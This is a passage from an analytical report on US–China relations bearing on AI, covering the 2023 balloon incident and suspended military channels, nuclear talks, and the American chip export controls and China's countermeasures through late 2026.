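In the narrow and compartmentalised scenario, the two countries keep quarrelling but a few small arrangements survive. Wong proposed that Chinese and American researchers each keep chip design and advanced models to themselves, but work together on law, safety and regulation, where there is less to steal. He also wanted a joint committee of officials, scholars and company representatives that would meet often, with any in-person meetings on neutral ground. His boundary is harder to maintain than it looks, because shared safety tests can reveal sensitive information. An AI meeting that took place on schedule while the two governments were punishing each other over something else would be evidence for this scenario.

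Other governments, the United Nations or scientific bodies might also organize the cooperation. They would draft the texts and host the meetings, and Washington and Beijing would attend without making concessions directly to each other. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI*, written after Woodside, treats both countries' signing of the declaration at the Bletchley summit as the most telling sign of a shared interest. The researchers in The Strategist suggested building on the Australia Group, in which governments have coordinated their export controls on ingredients for chemical and biological weapons since the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s. The group could add AI models that help people make such weapons. But China is not a member, and if other governments wrote the rules without it, Beijing could reasonably see them as more controls aimed at China.

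## The balloon incident and the suspended military channels

The first crisis between the US and Chinese governments in 2023 began when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. An American fighter shot it down, and the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The crisis was unrelated to AI, but most proposals for handling AI accidents assume that officials will talk during a crisis like this.

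### From Alaska to South Carolina

The balloon entered American airspace over Alaska's Aleutian Islands on 28 January, according to Army Times (2023), and then crossed Canada. By Wednesday 1 February it was over the western United States, and Biden authorised the military to shoot it down once it could do so without undue risk to people below. The public learned of it on Thursday 2 February, when the Pentagon announced that a Chinese surveillance balloon was over Montana, which has one of the country's three nuclear missile silo fields. In *America's top diplomat is cancelling his high-stakes trip to China*, Lee (2023) reported for the Associated Press that commanders had fighters ready but advised against firing because the debris might hit someone. They thought the balloon could collect little information that Chinese satellites had not already gathered.

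Blinken was about to leave for Beijing, where his meetings were to begin on Sunday. On Friday 3 February, China's foreign ministry said in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Unintended Entry* (2023) that the balloon was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, which could barely steer and had blown far off course. The ministry expressed regret and blamed force majeure, a legal term for events beyond anyone's control. Blinken still postponed the trip. An American official told reporters that the administration had "noted" the regret but considered the violation of American airspace too serious for the visit to go ahead as planned. Blinken told Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, that he would come when conditions allowed.

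On Saturday 4 February, an F-22 fighter shot down the balloon off the coast of South Carolina. Austin said in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement From Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III* that China had been using it "in an attempt to surveil strategic sites" and had violated American sovereignty. China, which had earlier expressed regret, protested the next morning. Its Foreign Ministry called the shoot-down "a clear overreaction" in *The Foreign Ministry Issues Statement on the US Claim* (2023) and pointed out that the Pentagon itself had said the balloon threatened nobody on the ground.

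Within hours of the shoot-down, Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, and Wei declined. The Pentagon disclosed the refusal on 7 February. Its spokesman, Pat Ryder, said that lines between the two militaries were "particularly important in moments like this" (Ruwitch, NPR, 2023). Two days later the Chinese defence ministry said that Washington had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for a conversation (Radio Free Asia, *China's defense minister snubs US counterpart over balloon shooting*, 2023).

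### What the balloon was

The evidence favours the American account of the equipment, though not everything American officials said at the time. A State Department official told reporters on 9 February that photographs from U-2 aircraft showed equipment for intercepting signals, which a weather balloon would not need, and that the manufacturer had direct ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. In June The Japan Times (2023) cited media reports that a preliminary American analysis had found off-the-shelf American parts alongside specialised Chinese equipment for taking photographs and videos. But that same week the Pentagon concluded that the balloon had not collected any intelligence while crossing the United States. This is hard to reconcile with Austin's statement that China was using it to watch strategic sites, unless American countermeasures prevented it from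 collecting anything. Ryder said only that the military had taken steps to limit collection.

China never accepted that the balloon was a spying device. In its protest, the foreign ministry mentioned the rights of "the company concerned" without naming the company. Spokesman Wang Wenbin called the flight an isolated accident and accused Washington of using it as a pretext to sanction Chinese firms, according to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World. He also claimed that American balloons had flown over China more than ten times since the start of 2022, which the White House denied.

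Levine and Freeman (2023), China specialists at USIP, thought the balloon was most likely military but that China's leaders did not mean to send it over Montana that week. Xi wanted Blinken's visit and had little reason to risk it for low-value intelligence. They suggested that Xi had approved a general balloon programme, that the PLA branch in charge of space and electronic warfare ran it on its own schedule, and that nobody checked that schedule against the diplomatic calendar. Something similar may have happened in 2011, when the PLA tested a stealth fighter during a visit by the American defence secretary, apparently to the surprise of China's civilian leaders. American officials could not have known in February 2023 whether China's leaders had sent the balloon over Montana on purpose.

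Domestic politics constrained both governments. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, said that Chinese leaders did not want to look weak or admit a lie, while Biden was under pressure from Republicans who thought he should have shot the balloon down sooner (Brunnstrom and Martina, 2023). The House voted unanimously to condemn China, and the administration put six Chinese entities on a trade blacklist. Blinken met Wang Yi at a security conference in Munich on 18 February, so the diplomats were talking again within two weeks, but the two militaries took ten months to resume talks.

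### What the military channels do

The two armed forces still had some contact after China's cancellations of August 2022. Wei met Austin in Cambodia that November, eight days after Biden and Xi met in Bali. The military channels differ in who takes part and how quickly they can talk.

| Channel | What it does | Contact resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Chiefs of the joint staffs | The most senior officers explain their intentions to each other | December 2023 |
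| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Defence officials discuss policy and plan the year's contacts | January 2024 |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, signed in 1998 | Naval and air officers go over recent encounters and the rules for safe behaviour | April 2024 |
| Defence ministers | The heads of the two ministries speak or meet | April 2024 |
| Theatre commanders | Officers whose forces operate in the same waters speak directly | September 2024 |

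The two countries also have a defence hotline, which was not on the August 2022 list of cancellations. According to AP (2023), it is more a procedure than a telephone. Under a 2008 agreement, one side requests a call or video conference on encrypted lines, and the other has 48 hours or more to reply. The two sides can speak immediately, but they rarely have. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea, and Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the US Navy, recalled that when the Americans called, "It just rang." The two militaries spoke about a day later. David Sedney, who negotiated the hotline for the Pentagon, said Chinese staff would answer test calls and holiday greetings, but when a matter was sensitive they promised to check with their leaders and did not call back.

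The way China makes decisions partly explains why Wei did not take Austin's call on 4 February. According to AP's sources, political leaders deliberate together, and a general has no authority to settle matters by telephone with a foreign officer. On this account, Wei could not have said much even if he had taken the call. This system does not explain why Beijing also cancelled routine meetings, for which leaders have months to prepare.

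### Why China kept the channels closed

Levine, McFarland and colleagues, in *Blinken's Beijing Trip*, a USIP analysis from June 2023, traced the closure to Chinese leaders' different view of risk. Chinese leaders regard the American ships and aircraft near China's coast as the main source of danger. A reliable hotline makes those patrols safer, so Beijing sees it as a "safety net" that lets Washington operate more provocatively. Without one, American commanders may keep their distance for fear that an accident could escalate. Chinese leaders also believe they can manage a crisis by raising the risk gradually.

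Beijing also objected to the American sanctions on Li Shangfu, who succeeded Wei as defence minister in March 2023. Washington had imposed them in 2018, when Li ran the PLA's equipment department and bought fighter jets and air-defence missiles from Russia. Beijing considered the sanctions demeaning and wanted them lifted before Li would meet Austin. The Pentagon said they did not prevent official business. In June, Li and Austin shook hands at a dinner during the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore, but did not hold talks.

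American officials replied that their forces would keep operating where international law allows everyone to operate. Closing the channels would therefore make the patrols more dangerous without stopping them. Ely Ratner, the Pentagon's senior official for the region, told the Senate that the difficulty of reaching the PLA was "really dangerous", and accused China of opening and shutting channels to show pleasure or displeasure. The patrols did continue, as the frequent Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in 2022 and 2023 show.

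But Beijing's objection has some substance. American officials have never offered fewer patrols in exchange for a working hotline, so from a Chinese point of view, China would be accepting the patrols it objects to and helping to make them safe. China also bears some of the risk of refusing a hotline. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea in April 2001, the only person killed was the Chinese pilot.

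### Close encounters in 2023

On 26 May 2023 a Chinese fighter flew across the nose of an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea, forcing the American plane to fly through its wake. On 3 June, while Austin and Li were both at the conference in Singapore, a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of the American destroyer *Chung-Hoon*, which was passing through the Taiwan Strait with a Canadian frigate. The *Chung-Hoon* slowed to avoid a collision, and the US military put the closest distance at about 140 metres. In October a Chinese fighter came within about three metres of an American B-52 bomber at night.

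The Pentagon counted over 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft between the autumn of 2021 and the autumn of 2023, more than in the whole previous decade, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *2023 China Military Power Report* (2023). It counted around 100 more against the aircraft of allies and partners. Ratner said that the Chinese pilots had manoeuvred recklessly, released flares or chaff (strips of material that confuse radar), or come too close too fast, according to an account of his briefing by the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force unit. The Pentagon also released images and videos, with details of 15 cases, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *China's air and maritime coercion*.

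The Pentagon made this count and decided which encounters were risky. The videos leave little doubt that some of the flying was dangerous, but the total would also rise if American aircraft flew more missions near China, and the Pentagon did not publish the number of missions. The count also cannot show that closing the channels in August 2022 made the flying worse, because it begins almost a year earlier, when the Pentagon already described the PLA as risky. The encounters show how many chances there were for an accident while the officers responsible were not speaking.

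### The partial repair

Blinken reached Beijing on 18 June and met Xi the next day. Both sides described the talks as constructive and agreed to keep senior officials in contact, but China did not agree to his request to reopen the military channels. Within days Biden called Xi a "dictator" at a fundraising event, and Beijing protested angrily. Unlike after the balloon incident, visits by American cabinet members continued.

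Li disappeared from public view at the end of August, and Beijing dismissed him on 24 October, ending the dispute over the sanctions against him. In November, Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to reopen the military channels. On 21 December General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke by video with General Liu Zhenli, his nearest Chinese equivalent, in the first conversation at that level since the summer of 2022. Brown stressed the need to avoid miscalculation and keep lines of communication open, while Liu told him to respect China's core interests, above all Taiwan.

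The other channels followed in 2024. In April, Austin spoke to Dong Jun, China's new defence minister. Robertson (2024), in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*, described the conversation as one of many contacts between officials trying to improve relations. But in November Dong refused to meet Austin at a conference in Laos, and the Chinese defence ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, described this as the first such breakdown in a year.

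### The suspended nuclear consultation

Nuclear talks broke down in the same way, though they did not concern daily encounters at sea. On 6 November 2023 State Department and Chinese foreign ministry officials met in Washington to discuss arms control and non-proliferation, the first such talks in nearly five years. The Pentagon had just estimated that China had more than 500 operational nuclear warheads and would probably have over 1,000 by 2030. American officials wanted China to be more open about the build-up and to agree on ways to reduce risk.

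There was no second round of arms control talks. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it had suspended discussions about holding one, saying that repeated American arms sales to Taiwan had damaged the political atmosphere. The defence ministry had given much the same reason for refusing Austin's call 17 months earlier. The State Department accused China of following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes went on. China still notified the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific that September.

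Linkage thus removes contact when the two sides need it most. The events that anger a government enough to cancel talks, such as a visit to Taiwan or a shoot-down, also tend to bring more ships and aircraft into the same area. Cancelling does little immediate harm, but both sides suffer if there is an accident. Washington did something similar when it postponed Blinken's trip, although it kept asking for the military calls. The postponement set back high-level diplomacy by more than four months, whereas the refused call did no visible harm, because the balloon was already in the sea and neither side wanted to go further. The same refusal could have been far more harmful after a collision with deaths on both sides.

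### The channels in late 2026

By December 2026 the two militaries were meeting more regularly than at any time since the channels closed. Officers reviewed encounters at sea and in the air in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, and they have agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A separate group for crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, the fourth such meeting according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). The American side discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The commander of China's Eastern Theater Command, which covers the Taiwan Strait, met the head of the US Indo-Pacific Command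 in Canada around the beginning of September, after two years without talks at that level.

The two sides still lack an arrangement for a major crisis. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) announced that the militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Progress has been slow, reportedly because of disagreements in Washington, whereas in 2023 Beijing was the reluctant side. The South China Morning Post's sources said Beijing seemed ready to finish the text, but the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what it should cover, according to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News (2026). A Chinese analyst told the Post that the existing groups are too junior and can deal only with close encounters, not with a confrontation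 over Taiwan or one involving nuclear weapons. Another source said there was still no crisis system run from the top of both governments, according to the Russian agency Interfax (2026).

Officials in Washington have also been preparing a visit to China by Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The article also reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that Washington wanted "strategic stability" but still insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. The channels have therefore recovered under two presidents who want good relations, and no dispute over Taiwan as serious as that of August 2022 has yet tested them.

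American and Chinese officials have resumed informal nuclear talks on the sidelines of meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and Chinese officials first raised the idea of visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. American officials also want routine advance notice of ballistic missile launches, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Kommersant's *WSJ*. China will not discuss limits while its arsenal of about 600 warheads is so much smaller than the American one of about 5,000. In November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement that mentioned nuclear risk reduction, and the three countries are to discuss it further, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). These contacts matter more than they would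 have a few years ago because the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

### When machines act faster than officials can talk

The 2008 hotline agreement allows 48 hours for a reply, and in 2009 the two sides took about 24 hours to speak. Such delays were tolerable when people flew the aircraft and steered the ships, because a pilot who comes too close can turn away or be ordered home. Software that flies a drone reacts in fractions of a second. If a Chinese drone and an American drone each classify the other's sudden turn as an attack, they could exchange fire before a duty officer in either country knows they have met.

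No telephone call could stop that first exchange, but a call could influence what happens next, because each government would have to decide whether the other had ordered the attack or lost control of a machine. The balloon incident shows how hard that is to judge. China claimed, in effect, that an uncrewed craft had gone off course by accident, and Washington did not believe it. As armed forces rely more on software, such claims will more often be true, but they will be no easier to check, because the evidence would be in the drone's code and records, which neither military would want to hand over. The planned AI incident channel will face the same problem.

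One reason to worry less is that nobody dies when a drone is lost, so leaders have more room to let the matter rest. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought the likely Iranian deaths would be disproportionate. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines and returned it five days later, after the two sides had talked. The comparison with 2023 is rough, because military channels were open in 2016 and the seizure of a small drone caused less embarrassment than the balloon over Montana.

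Since calls may come too late, the two sides need to agree on much before an incident, such as minimum distances between drones, signals that software on both sides can recognise, and a named officer who must answer within minutes. They could do this at the maritime meetings, where they already review rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. Beijing would have a stronger case for its old objection, however, because rules that make drone encounters safer would also make it easier for the United States to send drones close to the Chinese coast, and those patrols already put no American crew at risk.

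## American chip controls and China's countermeasures

The balloon crisis set relations back by a few months, but American controls on advanced chips have strained them continuously since October 2022. These controls directly affect AI because they withhold the hardware that companies need to train frontier models. China responded with countermeasures, mostly on minerals, and by 2025 each government could hurt important industries in the other country.

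### Why chips

An AI model depends on data, skilled researchers, algorithms and computing power. Data and published algorithms cross borders easily, and China trains plenty of researchers, but computing power comes from physical chips, which customs officers can stop.

Very few companies supply these chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that train large models. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Almost every step relies on some American tool or software, so Washington claims authority even over chips that never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to a chip if the factory used certain American technology to make it. A Taiwanese factory may therefore need a licence from Washington to ship to a Chinese customer.

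### The rule of 7 October 2022

Until 2022 Washington had mostly restricted sales to particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, applied to the whole of China. It created a category of advanced chips, and the bureau announced that it would refuse most applications to sell them there. The rule also required licences for parts for Chinese supercomputers, for equipment that could make advanced chips in China, and for Americans helping Chinese factories make such chips. Without the limits on equipment and expertise, Chinese manufacturers might have replaced the chips they could no longer buy within a few years.

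A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions, one of which was a performance score of 4,800 or more. The score was the number of operations the chip could perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on. A chip can typically handle twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers in the same time, so multiplying by length gives the same score for both and stops a manufacturer from choosing the more flattering figure.

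The other condition was the speed of the links between chips. No single chip can train a large model, so engineers divide the work among thousands, which must exchange results after every step. If the links are slow, the chips are idle much of the time. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the limit was 600 gigabytes a second, counting traffic in both directions.

### How the A800 passed, and how Washington closed the gap

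Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, could perform 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 624 by 8 gives 4,992, just over the 4,800 threshold. Its links carried 600 gigabytes a second, which met the second condition, so it needed a licence.

In November 2022 Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which was essentially the same chip with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. Its score was still 4,992, but its links were now too slow for the controls to apply, so Nvidia could sell it freely. In 2023 Nvidia made the H800 in the same way from its newer and far more powerful H100. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #24* put sales of these chips to Chinese companies at $5 billion, although much of that was orders for delivery in 2024.

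On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department announced changes to close a gap in its chip controls. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, the department was dropping the condition on links between chips, keeping the performance threshold and adding a test of "performance density", which is a chip's performance score divided by its area in square millimetres. Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter, reported that a chip now needed a licence if it had a score of at least 4,800, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying many small chips that together matched a restricted one. For example, a chip with a score of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres is well below the 4,800 threshold but needs a licence because its density is about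 6.7.

Officials told reporters that the density test would capture the A800 and H800. It does, since the A800, for example, has an area of about 826 square millimetres and so a density of 6.04. But dropping the condition on link speed was enough by itself to capture the A800, because its total processing performance of 4,992 exceeds the 4,800 threshold.

| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Links (gigabytes a second) | Licence needed under the 2022 rule | Licence needed under the 2023 rule |
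|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No, until April 2025 |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the 2023 rule. Its performance score fell just short of 2,400, where a lower tier of restrictions began, and Nvidia gave it fast links to other chips because the rule no longer limited their speed.

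The 2023 rule also covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and the Commerce Department blacklisted two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Companies had asked for more warning before such rules took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. Even without the delay, Chinese buyers had stockpiled legally for a year.

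### The purpose of the controls

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind the controls in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule. He said Washington had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a narrower justification in the rule itself, stating that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which moves technology between companies and the armed forces, also made it hard to tell civilian buyers from military ones.

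These two justifications imply different policies. If Washington only wanted to keep chips from the Chinese military, it could in principle accept a civilian Chinese AI industry as strong as its own, provided it could tell the two apart. It could not accept such an industry if it wanted the largest possible lead. The 2023 rule cites an American law under which national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science and technology. *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a legal analysis published on Mondaq, concludes that the bureau's main concern was to preserve American leadership in AI.

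Chinese officials who call the controls containment can quote American sources in support. China challenged the first rule at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and its diplomats have argued since then that Washington stretches "national security" to cover commercial rivalry. Sullivan replied in April 2023 that the measures were narrow and not the "technology blockade" Beijing described. Trade in most goods continued, but the controls widened in each of the next two years, which made his reassurance harder to believe.

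### The exchange of measures in 2023

China had no advanced chips to withhold, but it had a large market and dominated the supply of several minerals. It used the market first. On 21 May 2023, after a seven-week review, the Cyberspace Administration announced that products from Micron, an American memory-chip maker, posed "relatively serious" security risks and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The agency published no technical evidence. Chinese customers could buy similar chips from South Korean or domestic companies, so the measure hurt Micron more than it hurt them.

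On 3 July, days after the Netherlands published its own export limits on chip-making machines under American pressure, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. China produced about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium and about 60 per cent of its germanium. Both metals are used in specialised chips, radar and fibre optics. China's recorded exports of both fell to zero in August, then resumed as officials issued licences. On 20 October, three days after the second American chip rule, China announced that exporters would also need licences for several kinds of graphite, the main material in the negative electrode of electric car batteries.

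Beijing did not plan each of these measures as a reply to the latest American one. The timing of the graphite announcement suggests retaliation, but governments prepare such rules over months, and China's ministry of commerce said that none of the licensing requirements targeted a particular country. Like the American rules, the Chinese measures required a licence and let officials decide how often to refuse, and they showed that Beijing could impose further restrictions.

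On 9 August 2023 Biden signed an order extending restrictions from goods to American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology and certain kinds of AI. He wanted to stop American investors from giving Chinese firms their expertise and contacts, which often matter more than the money. The Treasury's rules implementing the order took effect in January 2025. They require investors to report deals with Chinese developers of AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and they ban deals involving the most powerful or military systems.

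Later that August Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, went to China. She and her Chinese counterpart, Wang Wentao, agreed to exchange information on how each country enforced its export controls, but she refused his request to ease them. On 29 August, while she was still in the country, Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale without any announcement. When the Canadian firm TechInsights took the phone apart, it found an advanced processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, of a kind that the 2022 controls should have made very difficult to produce. Chinese social media users celebrated with mock advertisements showing Raimondo as the phone's brand ambassador. She told Congress in September that she had been upset but saw no evidence that China could make such chips at scale.

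### From the H20 to the H200

The Biden administration added two more sets of controls before it left office. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States the next day. The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it required authorisation for advanced chips worldwide. It exempted 18 close partners and limited sales to most other countries. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes a series of such rules in the last weeks of Biden's presidency and the first weeks of Trump's. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the diffusion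 rule.

Trump was less consistent than Biden about sales to China. In April 2025 his administration required licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip there, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. In July he reversed the decision. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the reversal was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. China had begun requiring licences to export rare earths that April, and car makers needed them to keep their assembly lines running. In August Nvidia agreed to give the American government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China.

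Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors", after members of Congress had proposed that chips should report their location. Nvidia denied that it did. The suspicion also matters for AI agreements, because one of the more promising ways to verify limits on training is to use chips that report where they are and how their owners use them. Beijing may not accept such features in a treaty if it regards them as espionage in the chips it buys.

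In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to China, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the American government. The rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced presumed refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a performance score below 21,000. That ceiling was more than four times the threshold of 2022 and 2023. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's score. Sales of a chip to China could not exceed half the number sold in the United States, an independent American laboratory had to test each shipment, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

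China did not rush to buy the American chips on offer. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Stanford University's DigiChina project published specialists' assessments of the results in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote that earlier openings for chip sales had come to nothing because Beijing delayed purchases while officials debated whether they would deepen dependence on American technology. Chinese AI companies wanted the chips, but security officials would tolerate them only as a stopgap. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies added that China has a particular reason to hesitate, because buying more Nvidia chips means relying on factories in Taiwan.

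### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies also gained access to advanced chips by renting them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The American government had advised that selling computing power was a service that export law did not cover, because the customer received no goods, software or technology.

The Commerce Department reversed that position on 16 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give a Chinese-owned company access to computing power with a combined score above 12 million, or about 760 H200s. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s with a combined score of about 32 million, so the threshold is little more than a third of that. Data centres that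 already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had earlier supported a bill to give it the power to restrict remote access, which suggests that it doubted whether existing law was sufficient. A data centre company challenging the rule in court could cite the department's support for the bill as evidence against it.

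The Commerce Department had resisted the rule, according to Republic World's *US Tightens AI Chip Export Rules Ahead Of Trump-Xi Meeting*, which relays CNN's reporting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pushed for it, and the department's announcement said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Lutnick was under pressure over reports that his officials had overlooked the smuggling of Nvidia chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the rule the "first good-faith effort to actually close loopholes" in a year and a half, though its effect will depend on how willingly the department enforces it.

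The announcement came three days before Trump was to meet Xi in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report, noted that Trump often makes technology threats before such meetings, but the dispute inside his administration makes it hard to know whether he timed the announcement as a tactic. China's foreign ministry condemned the rule the next day, and Beijing promised whatever countermeasures were necessary, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The two leaders met on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the meeting as warm. Their trade truce, which they had already extended, was still due to expire on 10 January 2027.

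### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

The best evidence that the controls constrain Chinese companies is how hard those companies have worked to get around them. They stockpiled chips, rented them abroad and bought smuggled ones. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Domestic production has been a poor substitute, at least until recently. An American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions worldwide. The gap between the best American and Chinese models on the September 2026 index is also what one would expect if China were short of computing power, though it could have other causes.

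DeepSeek is the main evidence against the controls' effectiveness. Brundage and Werner (2025) argued in *America First Meets Safety First* that the controls had pushed Chinese researchers to use their chips more efficiently, and that DeepSeek's R1 model beat several leading American models with a fraction of the computing power. They still thought the controls had, on balance, slowed China's progress, but that Washington was only postponing the arrival of very powerful Chinese AI, partly because a tenfold increase in computing power brings much less than a tenfold improvement in results.

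DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it had trained on H800s, chips that could legally be sold to China until October 2023. R1's success shows that the first rule had a serious gap, but it is weak evidence of what a rule without that gap would have done. Chinese companies then bought H20s until April 2025. From July 2025 Washington was willing to sell again but Beijing held back, so for most of the time since then part of China's shortage has been its own government's choice. The strictest form of the American policy has therefore hardly been tested.

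American companies warned early that restricting sales would help their Chinese competitors. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on one such warning, that Chinese products would fill the gap. Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 suggests that it sees the same opportunity. It is too early to tell whether Chinese chip makers will use the guaranteed demand to catch up. If they do, the controls will have slowed Chinese AI in the 2020s but reduced American influence over it later.

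### The effect on AI talks

One view holds that the controls undermine cooperation by making every American safety proposal look like another attempt at containment. Beijing's first reaction to Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities that Anthropic released to a limited group in 2026, supports this view. According to Lee, Chinese officials took the warnings about it for American hype or a pretext for cutting off Chinese access. China's delegation also complained about the controls at the Geneva talks on AI in 2024. After the November 2026 rule, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that Beijing was watching for a shift from "strategic stability to strategic containment" (HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*).

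Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing negotiates seriously only when it fears falling behind. They can point to China's response to Mythos, which Lee reports went from scepticism to concern that American companies would keep such systems to themselves while Chinese telephone networks and logistics remained exposed to them. That concern gave Beijing a reason to support common practices on misuse and crisis communication. Defenders add that if the United States had no lead, its legislators would be even less willing to accept limits.

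American chip controls have not made talks on AI impossible. Biden and Xi agreed to hold such talks less than a month after the October 2023 rule, and the November 2026 rule did not stop the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing has complained about chips in almost every setting, but it has not made their release a condition of attending. The controls may still limit what talks can achieve, because Chinese officials may attend but refuse anything that involves inspections or sharing tests, where they would be most likely to suspect a trap.

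The lead has not gained Washington much either. It used chips as leverage but obtained only rare-earth magnets and a share of Nvidia's revenue. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, wrote in the same DigiChina forum that each control now invites retaliation and gives neither side lasting leverage. He wanted to respond to Mythos with crisis channels and joint work on defence, and suggested that Washington at least consider letting China use such models to protect Chinese networks.

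### Trading chips for safety commitments

If Beijing wants chips, Washington could in theory offer them in return for safety commitments, such as independent tests of large Chinese models or a limit on the most dangerous kinds of training. American officials have rejected the idea. Raimondo told reporters in Beijing that she would not negotiate over national security, and the Biden administration took the same position before the Geneva talks.

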